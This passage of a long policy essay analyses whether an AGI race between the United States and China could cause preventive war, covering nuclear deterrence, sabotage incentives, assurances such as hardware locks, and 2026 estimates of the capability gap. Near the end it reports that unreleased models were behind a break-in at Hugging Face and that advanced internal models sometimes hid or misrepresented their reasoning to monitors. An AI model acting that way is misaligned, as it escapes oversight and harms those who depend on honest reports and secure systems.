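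| Disable command networks | Unknown; the weaknesses may already exist | Backup links, paper codes and orders prepared in advance | Short for codes and orders; years to rebuild a network |
| Combine a first strike with a missile shield | Two to five years after gaining a large AI lead, by Pimpale's estimate | Decoys, more missiles and other means of delivery | Months for some decoys; years for new weapons |

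The estimate for submarines assumes that research continues at roughly its normal pace. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives an illustration, not a forecast, in which AI has made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. The US Navy plans to build 12 Columbia-class missile submarines. In this scenario, before the last of them first went on patrol, the science would already be 50 years beyond the level planners expected at the end of that submarine's service. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) adds that building the first Columbia-class submarine is scheduled to take from 2020 to 2031, and that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade.

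Speeding up research tenfold would cut Stefanick's 20 years to two only if research were the sole obstacle. An attacker would also have to build the sensors and place them across the oceans, partly in waters that hostile navies patrol. Fearon stresses that it takes time to get from an idea to a working weapon in the field, because the process involves factories, training and thousands of small decisions. Other states would see much of this work and could develop countermeasures. Pimpale replies that the side with better AI would also develop answers to those countermeasures more quickly.

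A sudden improvement in software is more worrying because a rival might not see it. The leader could extract much more from the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects, without any visible change. Winter-Levy and Lalwani therefore treat a very fast advance in AI as the main exception to their view that deterrence will probably survive. They suggest looking for weaknesses in nuclear systems now, since that would be useful whether the advance came quickly or slowly.

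### When a first strike would only partly succeed

Most nuclear scholars think a first strike that destroys 90 per cent of an arsenal is still a disaster for the attacker, because the remaining 10 per cent can destroy its cities. American governments have long taken a different view, known as damage limitation. On this view, losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and the ability to limit damage makes a country's threats more believable.

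Damage limitation changes who wins Fearon's auction. Suppose the leader would lose 10 by backing down in a dispute, the laggard would lose 20, and each would lose 100 in a nuclear war. The leader will accept at most a 10 per cent risk of war and the laggard 20 per cent, so the laggard wins. If AI lets the leader cut its own war losses to 40, it will accept a risk of up to 25 per cent and win instead. A regime facing overthrow is still safe, because it would accept a 90 per cent risk, while a leader that values its removal at 5 would accept only 12.5 per cent. To outbid the regime, the leader would have to cut its losses below about 5.6. A partial ability to disarm the laggard therefore weakens the laggard in middling disputes long before it threatens the laggard's survival.

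Fearon accepts that AI might make a first strike more likely to succeed against forces that stayed as they are now. He doubts that a leader would launch one outside a crisis, and worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. In the earlier illustration, a government whose enemy had hidden submarines needed to be 90 per cent sure of an attack before striking. If AI cut a government's losses from striking first to half its losses from being struck, it would have reason to fire if it thought an attack slightly more likely than not.

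The laggard's efforts to protect itself can add to this danger. Launchers that drive faster have more accidents, and a government that fears losing contact with its forces may let junior officers decide when to fire. *Against racing to AGI* warns that as nuclear powers move towards hair-trigger alert, they will have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously. Fearon proposes making retaliatory forces more robust, though he acknowledges that this kind of arms race has its own risks. A laggard could thus keep its deterrent and still face a greater chance of nuclear war.

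### Winning without disarming the loser

A state with superintelligence might gain power over other countries without invading them, either by growing so rich that they depend on it or by turning a rival's citizens against their government. Winter-Levy considers such new forms of power possible but points out that wealth has given states little control over nuclear-armed countries. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, yet they cannot make it do things it strongly opposes. He adds that sanctions, propaganda and cyberattacks have at best a mixed record against nuclear-armed opponents.

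Nuclear threats work best against a clear demand or a visible attack. A laggard could credibly respond to a blockade that threatened to starve its people by raising the risk of war, but it could hardly threaten to destroy a city because its companies were losing customers or its best scientists were moving abroad. Each loss would be too small to justify a large risk of nuclear war, even if together they deprived the country of most of its influence. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads when it broke up in 1991, but they did not save it from economic failure and internal division. A government that feared the same end might still see a rival's AGI as a threat to its survival, even without an invasion.

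Fearon expects AI to make propaganda more effective, but mainly at spreading distrust. Social media have already divided democratic societies into groups with incompatible accounts of the facts, and he thinks AI is more likely to deepen these divisions than to unite a population behind whatever the AI's owner wants. That would weaken a state without giving a rival control of it. The leading state's own society would be exposed to similar campaigns, so it might gain no advantage.

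He makes one large exception. If AI could reliably brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, or the people who operate its nuclear forces, he is not sure anything could be done. He considers such mind control unlikely, but his confidence that AGI will not overturn nuclear deterrence depends on no state gaining this ability first. Short of that, he worries more about terrorists than about a victorious superpower, because AI could help small groups make biological and chemical weapons. The United States and China would share an interest in preventing this, as the superpowers once did in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. But the research that makes biological and chemical weapons possible also produces vaccines and is much harder to monitor.

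## The view that attack is unlikely and can be made less attractive

Leaders who could safely wait may still attack if they believe waiting will ruin them. Several analysts, most of them at RAND, consider this danger real but small in an AGI race, and think governments can reduce it without threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

### When a preventive attack would look worthwhile

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios in which pressure to act early might lead to war, and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Patell and Guest place Burdette's work at the opposite end of the debate from that of Hendrycks and his co-authors, who think preventive conflict is much more likely.

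In issue 430 of *Import AI*, his newsletter on AI research, Clark (2025) quotes the framework's four variables from the study. The examples below are illustrative.

| What leaders weigh | Attack looks better if | Attack looks worse if |
|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | AGI brings sudden and lasting dominance | Its benefits spread slowly and others can copy them |
| How well force would work | The rival's project depends on a few sites | The project could soon resume elsewhere |
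| What force would cost | The victim cannot hit back | The victim has nuclear weapons |
| Whether conflict is coming anyway | They expect extreme demands from a stronger rival | They expect to be able to live with a stronger rival |

Before choosing war, leaders would have to believe that power would shift irreversibly to an enemy determined to use it to destroy them, and that force could prevent this without starting a general war that destroyed them anyway. These beliefs are hard to hold together, which helps explain the low estimate. A rival strong enough to be terrifying with AGI can usually retaliate before it has AGI. Leaders also have the least evidence that an attack is necessary when the rival's project is young and weak, and by the time the evidence is convincing, the rival may be better able to defend itself.

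Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. Another version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, gives the same result for preventive attacks, which can include strikes short of war. This finding suggests that the leader is the more likely attacker, whereas most arguments about sabotage concern a frightened laggard.

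The four variables may explain why. A state that already has AGI no longer has to guess whether the technology matters, and AGI may make its attack more effective and reduce the losses it would suffer as a result. In the earlier calculation, a laggard that stood to lose 100 and expected to lose 45 from retaliation would launch a missile strike only if it thought the danger was above 50 per cent. Suppose the leader would lose only 50 if its monopoly ended, but AGI has cut its expected losses from retaliation to 9. If a strike would again remove 90 per cent of the danger, the leader's threshold is 9/(0.9 × 50) = 0.2, or 20 per cent, and the leader may be almost certain that the rival will eventually catch up.

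That result depends on retaliation doing little harm to the leader. If the rival has a secure nuclear force and the leader's expected loss from retaliation is 60, the threshold rises above 1 and the leader never attacks. A leader determined to keep its monopoly would therefore be most dangerous to countries that have promising AI projects but neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector.

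Burdette and Demelash think preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's lead to last. Clark sees a dilemma in this for people who advise governments on AI, because telling leaders how powerful the technology may become lets them prepare for it but could also persuade one of them to attack.

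### What AGI can do and what leaders believe

Karl Mueller, who helped write RAND's critique of MAIM, argues in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that an AI race would cause a war only if two conditions were met. The race would have to give leaders a new motive for using force, such as fear or overconfidence, and deterrence would have to fail to stop them from acting on it. Most discussion of AGI concerns the motive, but Mueller concentrates on the decision to act, which depends on what leaders believe AGI will do, whether or not they are right.

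This makes Fearon's account of nuclear weapons less reassuring. Even if no AI could ever find all of a country's submarines, a government that believed its rival was about to find them might attack. Leaders could also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a technology that was decisive. They would then see no reason to attack and might discover too late that they had lost their independence. Calming a rival's fears therefore makes war less likely, but it doesn't protect the rival if those fears are justified.

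Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and he thought armies and economies would take several more years to absorb it. His framework does not depend on this timetable, because a government that expects AGI much sooner, as Brundage does, will act on that expectation. But a shorter timetable leaves less time for the measures Mueller recommends.

He also points out that China's leaders may see the race differently from American strategists. They might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and use them more effectively. Bombing the laboratories they hoped to learn from would then be counterproductive. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Patell and Guest, however, cite evidence that after Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated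 the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

Mueller advises the leading state to avoid exaggerating what AGI will do for its armed forces. He admits that the US government has little influence over this, since AI companies attract investment by promising extraordinary results. He also warns elsewhere in the chapter that when a state's words and actions conflict, foreigners believe the actions. An American official who called AGI an ordinary technology while the country spent enormous sums on it would probably not persuade the Chinese government.

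His general case for optimism is that deterrence usually works. States are often hostile to each other but rarely go to war, and leaders tend to avoid risks they know are large. He sees no reason why deterrence should work less well in disputes over AI, unless leaders come to believe that AI has made the world much more dangerous. That is a large exception, because it is the situation that worries the other side of the debate.

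### Three ways to discourage an attack

An attacker has many possible targets, including data centres, chip factories, power lines, AI models and the people who build or finance them. It could use missiles, hackers, saboteurs, assassins or threats. Mueller sorts the defender's options by whether they make an attack less likely to succeed, more harmful to the attacker, or less attractive than peace.

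He calls the defensive approach "protect and preempt". A state can intercept attacks, hide its important sites, harden them, or keep enough spare capacity at home and in allied countries to recover. These measures don't depend on anyone believing a promise or a threat, but the state has to spend money on most of them in advance and accept slower AI progress. A determined enemy can also look for whatever remains unprotected. Even good defences may not prevent an attack when the attacker risks almost nothing, because it can try even with very poor odds of success. The approach also includes striking first at the weapons or agents the rival would use. If the United States or China did this to the other, it could start the war it was trying to prevent.

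"Threaten and respond" relies on retaliation. It looks inexpensive for the United States, which already maintains forces meant to deter China. The punishment would have to go beyond damaging the attacker's AI industry, because a state losing the race may gladly accept damage to its weaker projects in return for damaging the leader's. Nuclear and conventional forces probably do deter a large missile attack on either country. They are much less useful for deterring sabotage, such as corrupting a training run or setting fire to a substation, because few people would believe that either government would start a major war over it. A precise red line makes a threat more believable, but it also shows the rival how far it can safely go. Leaders often dislike committing themselves so firmly, and American and Russian leaders have failed to carry out several such threats in the past decade.

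Retaliation also requires the victim to know who attacked. Suppose a covert attack is worth 10 to the attacker, and the victim will impose a loss of 40 if it identifies the culprit. The threat deters the attack if the chance of identification is above 25 per cent. If the chance is 10 per cent, the loss would have to exceed 100 to deter the attack.

Mueller notes that an attack small enough to hide may also achieve little. But small attacks usually justify only small punishments. If the attack is worth 2 and a believable punishment is 5, a 10 per cent chance of identification gives an expected loss of 0.5, so the attack is still worthwhile. Raising the chance to 50 per cent raises the expected loss to 2.5, enough to deter the attack. Better identification can therefore deter small attacks when a harsher threat would not be believed, and it does not give the rival any new reason to feel insecure.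 Mueller considers the ability to trace small attacks clearly worthwhile, since a series of them could grow into a war.

The remaining approach, "reassure and reward", is to make the rival content to wait. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 because its leaders found their prospects in peace intolerable, and Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders feeling the same if they faced a decisive defeat in the AI race. The United States could offer joint research, exchanges of technology or greater openness about its projects. Even an international project that excluded China might help if Chinese leaders expected America's allies to restrain the United States.

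Rewards have to be believable too. A reputation for hostility changes slowly, and a leader can stop sharing technology once it no longer needs its rival to be patient. Mueller therefore favours benefits that continue as long as the other side behaves well. These give the rival a reason to keep the peace, but the early commitment example depended on the rising state keeping its word. A rival that depends on American models for its economic growth may even feel more threatened, because Washington can withdraw them.

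Governments would naturally use all three approaches together, but some of the measures undermine each other. Sharing AI technology may reduce a rival's suspicion while improving its ability to attack. The forces needed for retaliation can look like preparations for a first strike. A state cannot both protect its data centres as well as possible and leave them exposed to reassure its rival. Mueller would start with measures that largely avoid these conflicts. He would remove the most obvious weaknesses, have specialists search for less obvious ones by planning attacks as an enemy would, improve the tracing of covert attacks, and talk to China about risks that both countries face. He expects private companies to resist paying for spare capacity unless they are convinced they need it.

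### Riding out the transition

During the Cold War, a force could "ride out" an attack if it could absorb it and still retaliate. Frelinger and Mueller borrow the term for their AGI Rideout strategy. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter the military capabilities that rivals may gain from AI. The aim is to avoid a strategic disaster however AI develops and to keep as many choices open as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

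A government that expects to survive losing the race to AGI has less reason to attack the likely winner. Being able to counter a rival's new weapons is therefore as important to the strategy as protecting data centres. Making only the leader's AI projects resilient reduces the reward for sabotage, but the trailing state remains just as afraid of what the leader will do next.

Mazarr has a similar aim and relies more on diplomacy. His proposal, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", has four parts:

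- The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress and show restraint in using new AI capabilities.
- Each keeps a close watch on the other's projects and on signs of accidents or misuse.
- The United States keeps investing in AI so that it does not fall decisively behind.
- It prepares the whole society for AI-related dangers, with better cybersecurity, protected infrastructure, trained citizens and plans for working through disruption.

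As Mazarr says, the promises would hardly be enough alone. They would not remove the incentive to sabotage in Root's basic game, but resilience and retaliation could. In the earlier example, a state gained one point by sabotage whatever its rival did. If better defences and the risk of punishment took 1.5 points from a saboteur each time, it would lose half a point instead, and each state would prefer to keep its promise anyway.

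Mazarr is confident that attack is unlikely because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, over years, and at different times in different fields. Scientists would still have to test discoveries and factories would still have to make products, so no country would gain complete superiority all at once. He thinks both governments will see this clearly enough to resist the temptation to attack. He also reports that most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. He considers AI-assisted terrorism and accidents the most pressing dangers, and attacks on a rival's data centres would not prevent them.

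He accepts that perceptions matter at least as much as reality and that a single visible threshold could change both governments' calculations. But it is risky to rely on leaders to notice that progress is gradual, since they may see only a series of alarming demonstrations. Progress made in small steps can also be very fast.

Suppose the laggard follows the same path as the leader, six months behind. If AI capability doubles once a year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable. If it doubles every month, the same delay makes the leader 64 times as capable. A state can prepare for the first gap with ordinary investment, but new power stations, hardened networks and trained staff might come too late for the second.

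Fast growth also makes recovery time more important. If capability doubles every month, a leader three months ahead is eight times as capable as the laggard. An attack that stopped the leader for six months would put the laggard three months ahead. If the leader recovered in one month, it would still be two months ahead and four times as capable, and the laggard would have gained little and made a powerful enemy. Resilience can therefore discourage sabotage even when the leader's advantage compounds, but it does so by making the leader's eventual victory, which the laggard fears, more certain.

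Whether the laggard can tolerate that depends on how quickly greater capability turns into usable power. Even if the rival's AI has grown 64 times stronger, a secure nuclear force only has to keep working, and Fearon thinks it will. Defenders of networks, factories and public institutions, however, have to keep up with each improvement in attack. AGI Rideout and Mazarr's proposal are most convincing if the nuclear force keeps working long enough for the laggard to repair failures in these other defenses.

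In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) considers how countries would compete in a world where AI accidents are normal, and finds that even modest advantages in resilience could compound into decisive ones. The study concerns accidents, not enemy attacks, but it gives governments a reason to pay for resilience even if they think war is unlikely. It also suggests that a country that invested heavily in resilience might give its rival a new reason to worry.

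Mazarr's third recommendation, continued investment, is in tension with the promises of restraint he proposes. Each side may define "not falling behind" as staying slightly ahead, and they cannot both do that. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, the second-place country's payoff comes from adopting AGI after the first country has developed it. A better payoff for second place eases the pressure, so quick adoption would help. However, the model assumes that both countries hold the same beliefs about the benefits and the risks, and they might disagree about both.

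### Whether a leader can prove its restraint

A state well ahead in the race could try to convince its rivals that it would not use its advantage to destroy them. Patell and Guest call this strategy "restraint" and the outcome rivals fear "trampling", meaning the use of AI to end their existence as independent countries. They argue that restraint would benefit the leader too, because it would suffer enormous losses in a preventive war even if it won. The United States made a similar trade-off at times during the Cold War, when it designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning.

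Their formal model assumes that a decisive advantage is coming, and in that case neither promises nor sacrifices made in advance are enough to prevent an attack. Real governments are less certain, so a smaller assurance may be enough. In the earlier example, a government gave each of the three conditions for domination a 70 per cent chance. That put the chance of all three at 34 per cent, just above its 30 per cent threshold for attacking. If the leader's assurances lower only the chance of hostile intent, to 60 per cent, the combined chance falls to about 29 per cent and the government waits.

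By the same calculation, restraint becomes difficult once the advantage is certain to be possible and within the leader's reach, because assurances must then bring the chance of hostile intent below 30 per cent. Rivals will need the strongest evidence just when the leader has the most power and may be reconsidering how to use it.

Patell and Guest suggest several modest measures that the United States could combine. Regular diplomacy would provide fresh evidence about current intentions and show whether the other side believed them, though it would not prove much about the distant future. Presidents could appoint officials with records of respecting other countries' sovereignty. AI companies could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could demand a larger role in decisions to use force, but the details would matter. One past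 bill defined a significant conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces for more than a week. A disarming attack by AI-controlled weapons might involve no soldiers and last only an afternoon, so that definition might not cover it.

Some of these signals could cause alarm. If the Pentagon announced new rules for secret weapons derived from AI, a rival might conclude that such weapons were nearly ready.

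#### Hostages and locks

A stronger assurance would take away some of what the leader could gain by breaking its word. The leader could place valuable assets with a third party and lose them if it attacked. Money is a poor choice, since a sum that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country with AGI, and if the deposit were returned on a fixed date, the leader could attack the next day. Patell and Guest prefer AI chips. The United States could keep a large number of them in a country it did not control and use them remotely for ordinary work. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival, so the United States would have to overcome both the rival and the host at once.

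The size of the deposit needed depends on how safe it would be to attack. If an aggressive leader would gain 100 by dominating its rival and could not fail, only chips worth more than 100 to it would deter it. Suppose instead that the attempt has an even chance of failing, and that failure would bring a loss of 40 from retaliation. The expected gain is then 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 40 = 30, so a deposit worth a little over 30 is enough. Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons and the argument for restraint therefore support each other, since a promise not to dominate a country is much easier to believe when trying to dominate it would be dangerous anyway.

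The leader could try to make itself unable to attack, rather than making an attack harmful to its own interests. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The leader might ensure that its AI systems lacked the abilities needed for trampling, or that they would refuse to use them even if the government ordered it. One proposed method is a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, a mechanism in AI hardware that would enforce agreed limits. This might be more convincing than a rule in software, because anyone who holds a model's files can cheaply retrain it to ignore such a rule. In 2025, the developers of the technology thought it might still need several years of work.

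Even reliable locks would leave other gaps. A rival would have to know that the leader had no secret data centre full of unlocked chips, which could require very intrusive inspections. An AI that could not design weapons might still make discoveries in physics or biology that human engineers turned into weapons. It might also help build a successor without the same limits. Blocking all of this would mean giving up much of the research that people want AGI to do. Permanent limits are also risky because developers would find it hard to correct a mistake they had locked in.

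Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain why inspections are such an obstacle. Civilian and military AI look almost identical, so an inspector who sees enough to check a promise also sees commercial and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree to make military AI recognisable, for instance by running it on separate networks with distinct hardware. They compare this with rockets, which the superpowers deployed in similar ways in the 1960s whether they were long-range missiles or space launchers. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos and spacecraft were launched from open pads, so anyone could tell them apart. Distinct hardware would reassure a rival about ordinary AI weapons, but less so about a general-purpose system that could move from civilian to military work overnight.

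Patell and Guest also consider more speculative devices. An "active shield" would be a weapon that could fire only in response to aggression, which designers would have to define precisely enough for a machine to recognise. The locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons are a partial precedent, but they restrain individuals and leave the government free to attack. Another device would automatically destroy or lock important American assets if the United States launched a first strike. A false alarm could set it off, and a rival that learned to imitate the triggering signal could use it as a weapon.

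None of these measures removes the commitment problem if the leader is certain to gain an overwhelming and permanent advantage. A laggard that expects to catch up needs them to work only until it does. If the leader would take two years to replace locked chips and the rival needs one year to close the gap, the lock has to hold only for that year. But the rival may never close the gap if the leader's advantage compounds, and a leader with AGI may be able to build unlocked chips much faster than anyone expected.

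Restraint can also conflict with resilience. Chips held abroad as a guarantee are useful only if the host can destroy them, which also makes them a good target for anyone else who wants to slow American AI. The leader would have to keep enough computing power at home to survive losing those chips, but not so much that it no longer cared about losing them.

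## Whether anyone could tell that a rival is near the threshold

The declining state in the earlier example knew when its rival would overtake it and by how much. Cold War governments knew less about each other, but they could photograph silos and count bombers, and they would have recognised a missile attack. They could also tell when another country had built the bomb. In 1949, American aircraft collected fallout from the first Soviet nuclear test within days. An AI project leaves no such trace, and experts do not agree on what a government should look for.

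In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, each contributor could choose a definition of AGI. In 2025, the political scientist Sarah Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage's forecast was for the end of 2027. They disagreed partly about the pace of research and partly about what AGI means. Kreps meant a system that can reason and plan across many fields under uncertainty, while Brundage's prediction concerned work done at a desk. A threat to attack any country that builds "AGI" would therefore take effect in different decades depending on whose definition applied.

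### Four unknowns

A leader who asks how close a rival is to AGI needs to know at least four things.

- **Where the threshold lies.** Some level of ability might upset the balance of power, but nobody knows which. There may be no such level. Delaney points out that the United States would not become supreme just by reaching superintelligence a week before China, because what matters is the size of the gap.
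- **How close the rival is.** A government could know exactly which abilities were dangerous and still not know whether its rival had them.
- **How quickly capability becomes power.** Brundage thinks AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. Fearon and Mazarr expect years of testing and manufacturing.
- **How long a lead lasts.** A lead that a rival can copy away in six months may not be worth a war.

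Spies might steal a model's test scores or the plans for its successor. But they can't find out whether the successor will be able to locate submarines, because its developers do not know either.

The lack of a clear threshold may also prevent some attacks. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007 because it could identify a stage in each project after which an attack might be too late. A government watching an AI project has no such deadline, so it can keep postponing an attack.

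### What doubt does to the decision

The attack example can include this doubt. Let θ be the declining state's estimate of the chance that the power shift comes within the year. If it comes, the state gets nothing afterwards. If it doesn't, the state can still fight next year on today's terms. Attacking now is worth 5 minus the cost of war, as before. Waiting is worth this year's prize of 1, plus 0.9 × (1 − θ) times the value of attacking.

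| Cost of war | Value of attacking now | Value of waiting | Attacking pays if θ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 + 2.7 × (1 − θ) | 0.26 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 + 1.8 × (1 − θ) | 0.44 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × (1 − θ) | never |

A government that was certain of the shift would attack at a cost of 2 or 3. If its analysts then persuaded it that the rival's new model might be much less useful than it looked, and θ fell to 0.2, it would wait. Doubt can also lead to an attack. A government that could see its rival was years behind might put θ at 0.02 and feel safe. If the rival then moved its work to sites that no one could inspect, the same government might raise its estimate to 0.3 and attack, even though the rival had made no progress.

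Uncertainty therefore makes a state less likely to attack if it would otherwise be sure of the danger, and more likely to attack if it would otherwise be sure it was safe. The effect is smallest when war would be very destructive. With the cost of war set at 4, the result is the same whether θ is 0.1 or 0.9, which is one reason nuclear weapons may affect the outcome more than good intelligence about AI.

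### Attacking on suspicion

In the models so far, neither state controls the power shift. In reality, someone decides whether to build the weapon, and that decision may depend on whether others are watching. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models this decision. A state can make a costly military investment that strengthens it only after a delay, and its adversary can attack during the delay. If the adversary can observe the investment perfectly, the model predicts peace however large the shift would be, because the threat of preventive war is credible and the state never starts the project. If the investment might go unnoticed, the state may be tempted to finish it in secret, before its adversary can respond. The adversary knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that a project exists.

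In an invented example, a state loses 1 by starting a secret project, gains 6 if nobody finds it in time, and loses a further 4 if the adversary finds it and attacks. The project is worth starting only if the chance of detection is below 50 per cent. Imperfect monitoring can therefore keep the peace, as long as the adversary can also avoid attacking states that have no project.

Debs and Monteiro's main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. In a post summarising their argument, they write that Washington invaded mainly to stop Iraq's suspected pursuit of nuclear weapons, which would have made Saddam Hussein's government safe from American attack. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had shaken the Bush administration's trust that its intelligence agencies could spot threats in time. The administration came to follow what people later called the "one percent doctrine", attributed to Vice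 President Dick Cheney, which held that the government should treat an unlikely but terrible danger as if it were certain. In September 2002 Saddam agreed to readmit United Nations inspectors after nearly four years, but their findings were ambiguous. The administration wanted conclusive evidence that Iraq had disarmed, and Iraq could not supply it. After the invasion it became clear that Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

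A threshold of 1 per cent makes more sense when the attacker expects an easy victory, because a state that strong loses almost nothing by fighting early, and even a very small suspicion makes attacking the better choice. Suppose the declining state in the example were certain to win, and fighting reduced its payoff by only 1. Attacking would be worth 9 and waiting would be worth 1 + 8.1 × (1 − θ), so it would do better to attack if θ were above about 0.012.

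North Korea, which did have a nuclear weapons programme, escaped invasion. Debs and Monteiro attribute this to the damage North Korea's conventional forces could do to the United States and its allies. They add that a North Korean bomb would have changed less, because Washington already had few options there. In their theory, war becomes more likely as information gets worse and as the expected shift in power grows relative to the losses from a preventive war.

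In an AGI race between the United States and China, information is poor, as it was in Iraq, and the feared shift in power is much larger. But a war would be far more destructive than one with North Korea, so the theory gives no clear prediction.

The political scientist David Lake objected that the Iraq war owed more to bias and self-delusion than to rational doubt. In his account, Washington ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes, and Saddam sent mixed signals because he was also addressing enemies at home and in the region. Many American officials were convinced that the programmes existed, and better monitoring does little to reassure a government that is already convinced. A Chinese or American leader convinced that the other side was hiding a superintelligence project might likewise treat an empty data centre as proof that the project was hidden somewhere else.

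The hopeful half of the theory is also weaker for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a state that gives up advanced AI loses medicines, software and tax revenue, whereas one that gives up a secret bomb programme saves money. If the secret project in the example also earned 3 from ordinary sales whatever happened, it would be worth starting unless the chance of detection was above 80 per cent. The rival could sincerely say that it was building the system for commercial reasons, and the system might still shift the balance of power.

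### Whether the period before AGI is the most dangerous

In "Racing Toward Clarity", her chapter of the collection, Kreps argues that states are most likely to miscalculate in a "pre-AGI zone", when they know that transformative AI is coming but can't judge one another's progress or intentions. She starts from what the political scientist Robert Jervis called the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. The dilemma is worst when nobody can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Advances in AI are harder to observe than missiles, which can be counted, because the important ones are in datasets, private code and company computers. Companies also set their own schedules, so a foreign government might mistake a commercial decision for national policy.

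She concludes that faster development could be safer if the main governments and companies could follow one another's progress. AGI might then help governments simulate the effects of a blockade or predict how a rival would read a military exercise. If rivals ran their own simulations with shared methods, their forecasts might begin to converge, and they would have fewer chances to misread each other.

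Her historical example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the superpowers contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. These crises all came after the atomic bomb had been used in war. They suggest that uncertainty can last long after a technology arrives, because governments still have to learn what their rivals will do with it.

A shorter ambiguous period leaves less time for accidents, but it can also make an attack more likely by concentrating the risk of a power shift into fewer years. Suppose there is a 65 per cent chance that the shift will come before the period ends. Spread evenly over ten years, this is about 10 per cent a year, and a state with a war cost of 2 waits every year. Over two years, it is about 41 per cent a year, and the same state attacks at once.

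Transparency is the useful part of Kreps's proposal, but she partly assumes it. She supposes that governments can see test results, the scale of training runs and similar signals. She also accepts that sharing them creates a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that shares while its rival hides may fall behind. Evidence from 2026 gives some idea of how much governments can see.

### How far ahead the leader is

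In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had examined. The developer's own results put the model about two months behind the American frontier, while CAISI's put it about eight months behind. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance and included some that developers could not have seen. Comparing some of the results with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows why the two estimates differ.

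| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 99% | 96% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Translating programs into another language (PortBench, unpublished) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

The American model solved more than twice as many hacking challenges as the other country's model, and those challenges matter more militarily than the mathematics tests. A rival that followed only the mathematics scores would think the two countries were level. Tests that almost every strong model passes also can't show how far ahead the best one is.

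Later estimates still disagreed about the size of the gap. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence had put the gap at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. It added that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 had topped a global ranking for agentic coding, in which AI carries out programming tasks by itself, but CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 still lagged behind the American frontier overall. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat the leading public American models in one set of coding tests and undermined the belief that China was six to 12 months behind. CAISI's preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability used a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the margin of error was wide. The Decoder,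 a website on AI, reported that Chinese models still trailed in hacking. It also cited a British estimate that open models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025.

By the autumn, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the performance gap at about 3 per cent. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation. These figures measure different things, and a small percentage gap in scores can represent many months of work. A leader who wanted grounds for reassurance or for alarm could find them in these reports.

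Even a perfect comparison of public models would leave out the most important ones, which are unreleased. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Those models still fell short of surpassing people in virtually every field, but recent breakthroughs had shocked the companies' researchers. If the best public Chinese model is eight months behind the best public American one, and an American company has kept a better model to itself for six months, the true gap is 14 months. The gap is smaller if a Chinese company is also holding back a better model, and the American government may not know whether that is happening.

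Outsiders have learned about unreleased AI models mainly from what the models did. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old, and unreleased models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI. A foreign government can infer from such events that a model is strong at something, but not whether it could also design an interceptor or break into a command network.

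Even the developers have an incomplete view of their own models. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid or misrepresented their reasoning to the people monitoring them. A spy with full access to the company's evaluations would see the same faulty results. Some insiders want companies to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. That might protect the public from misuse, but rivals would lose most of what they can now test for themselves.

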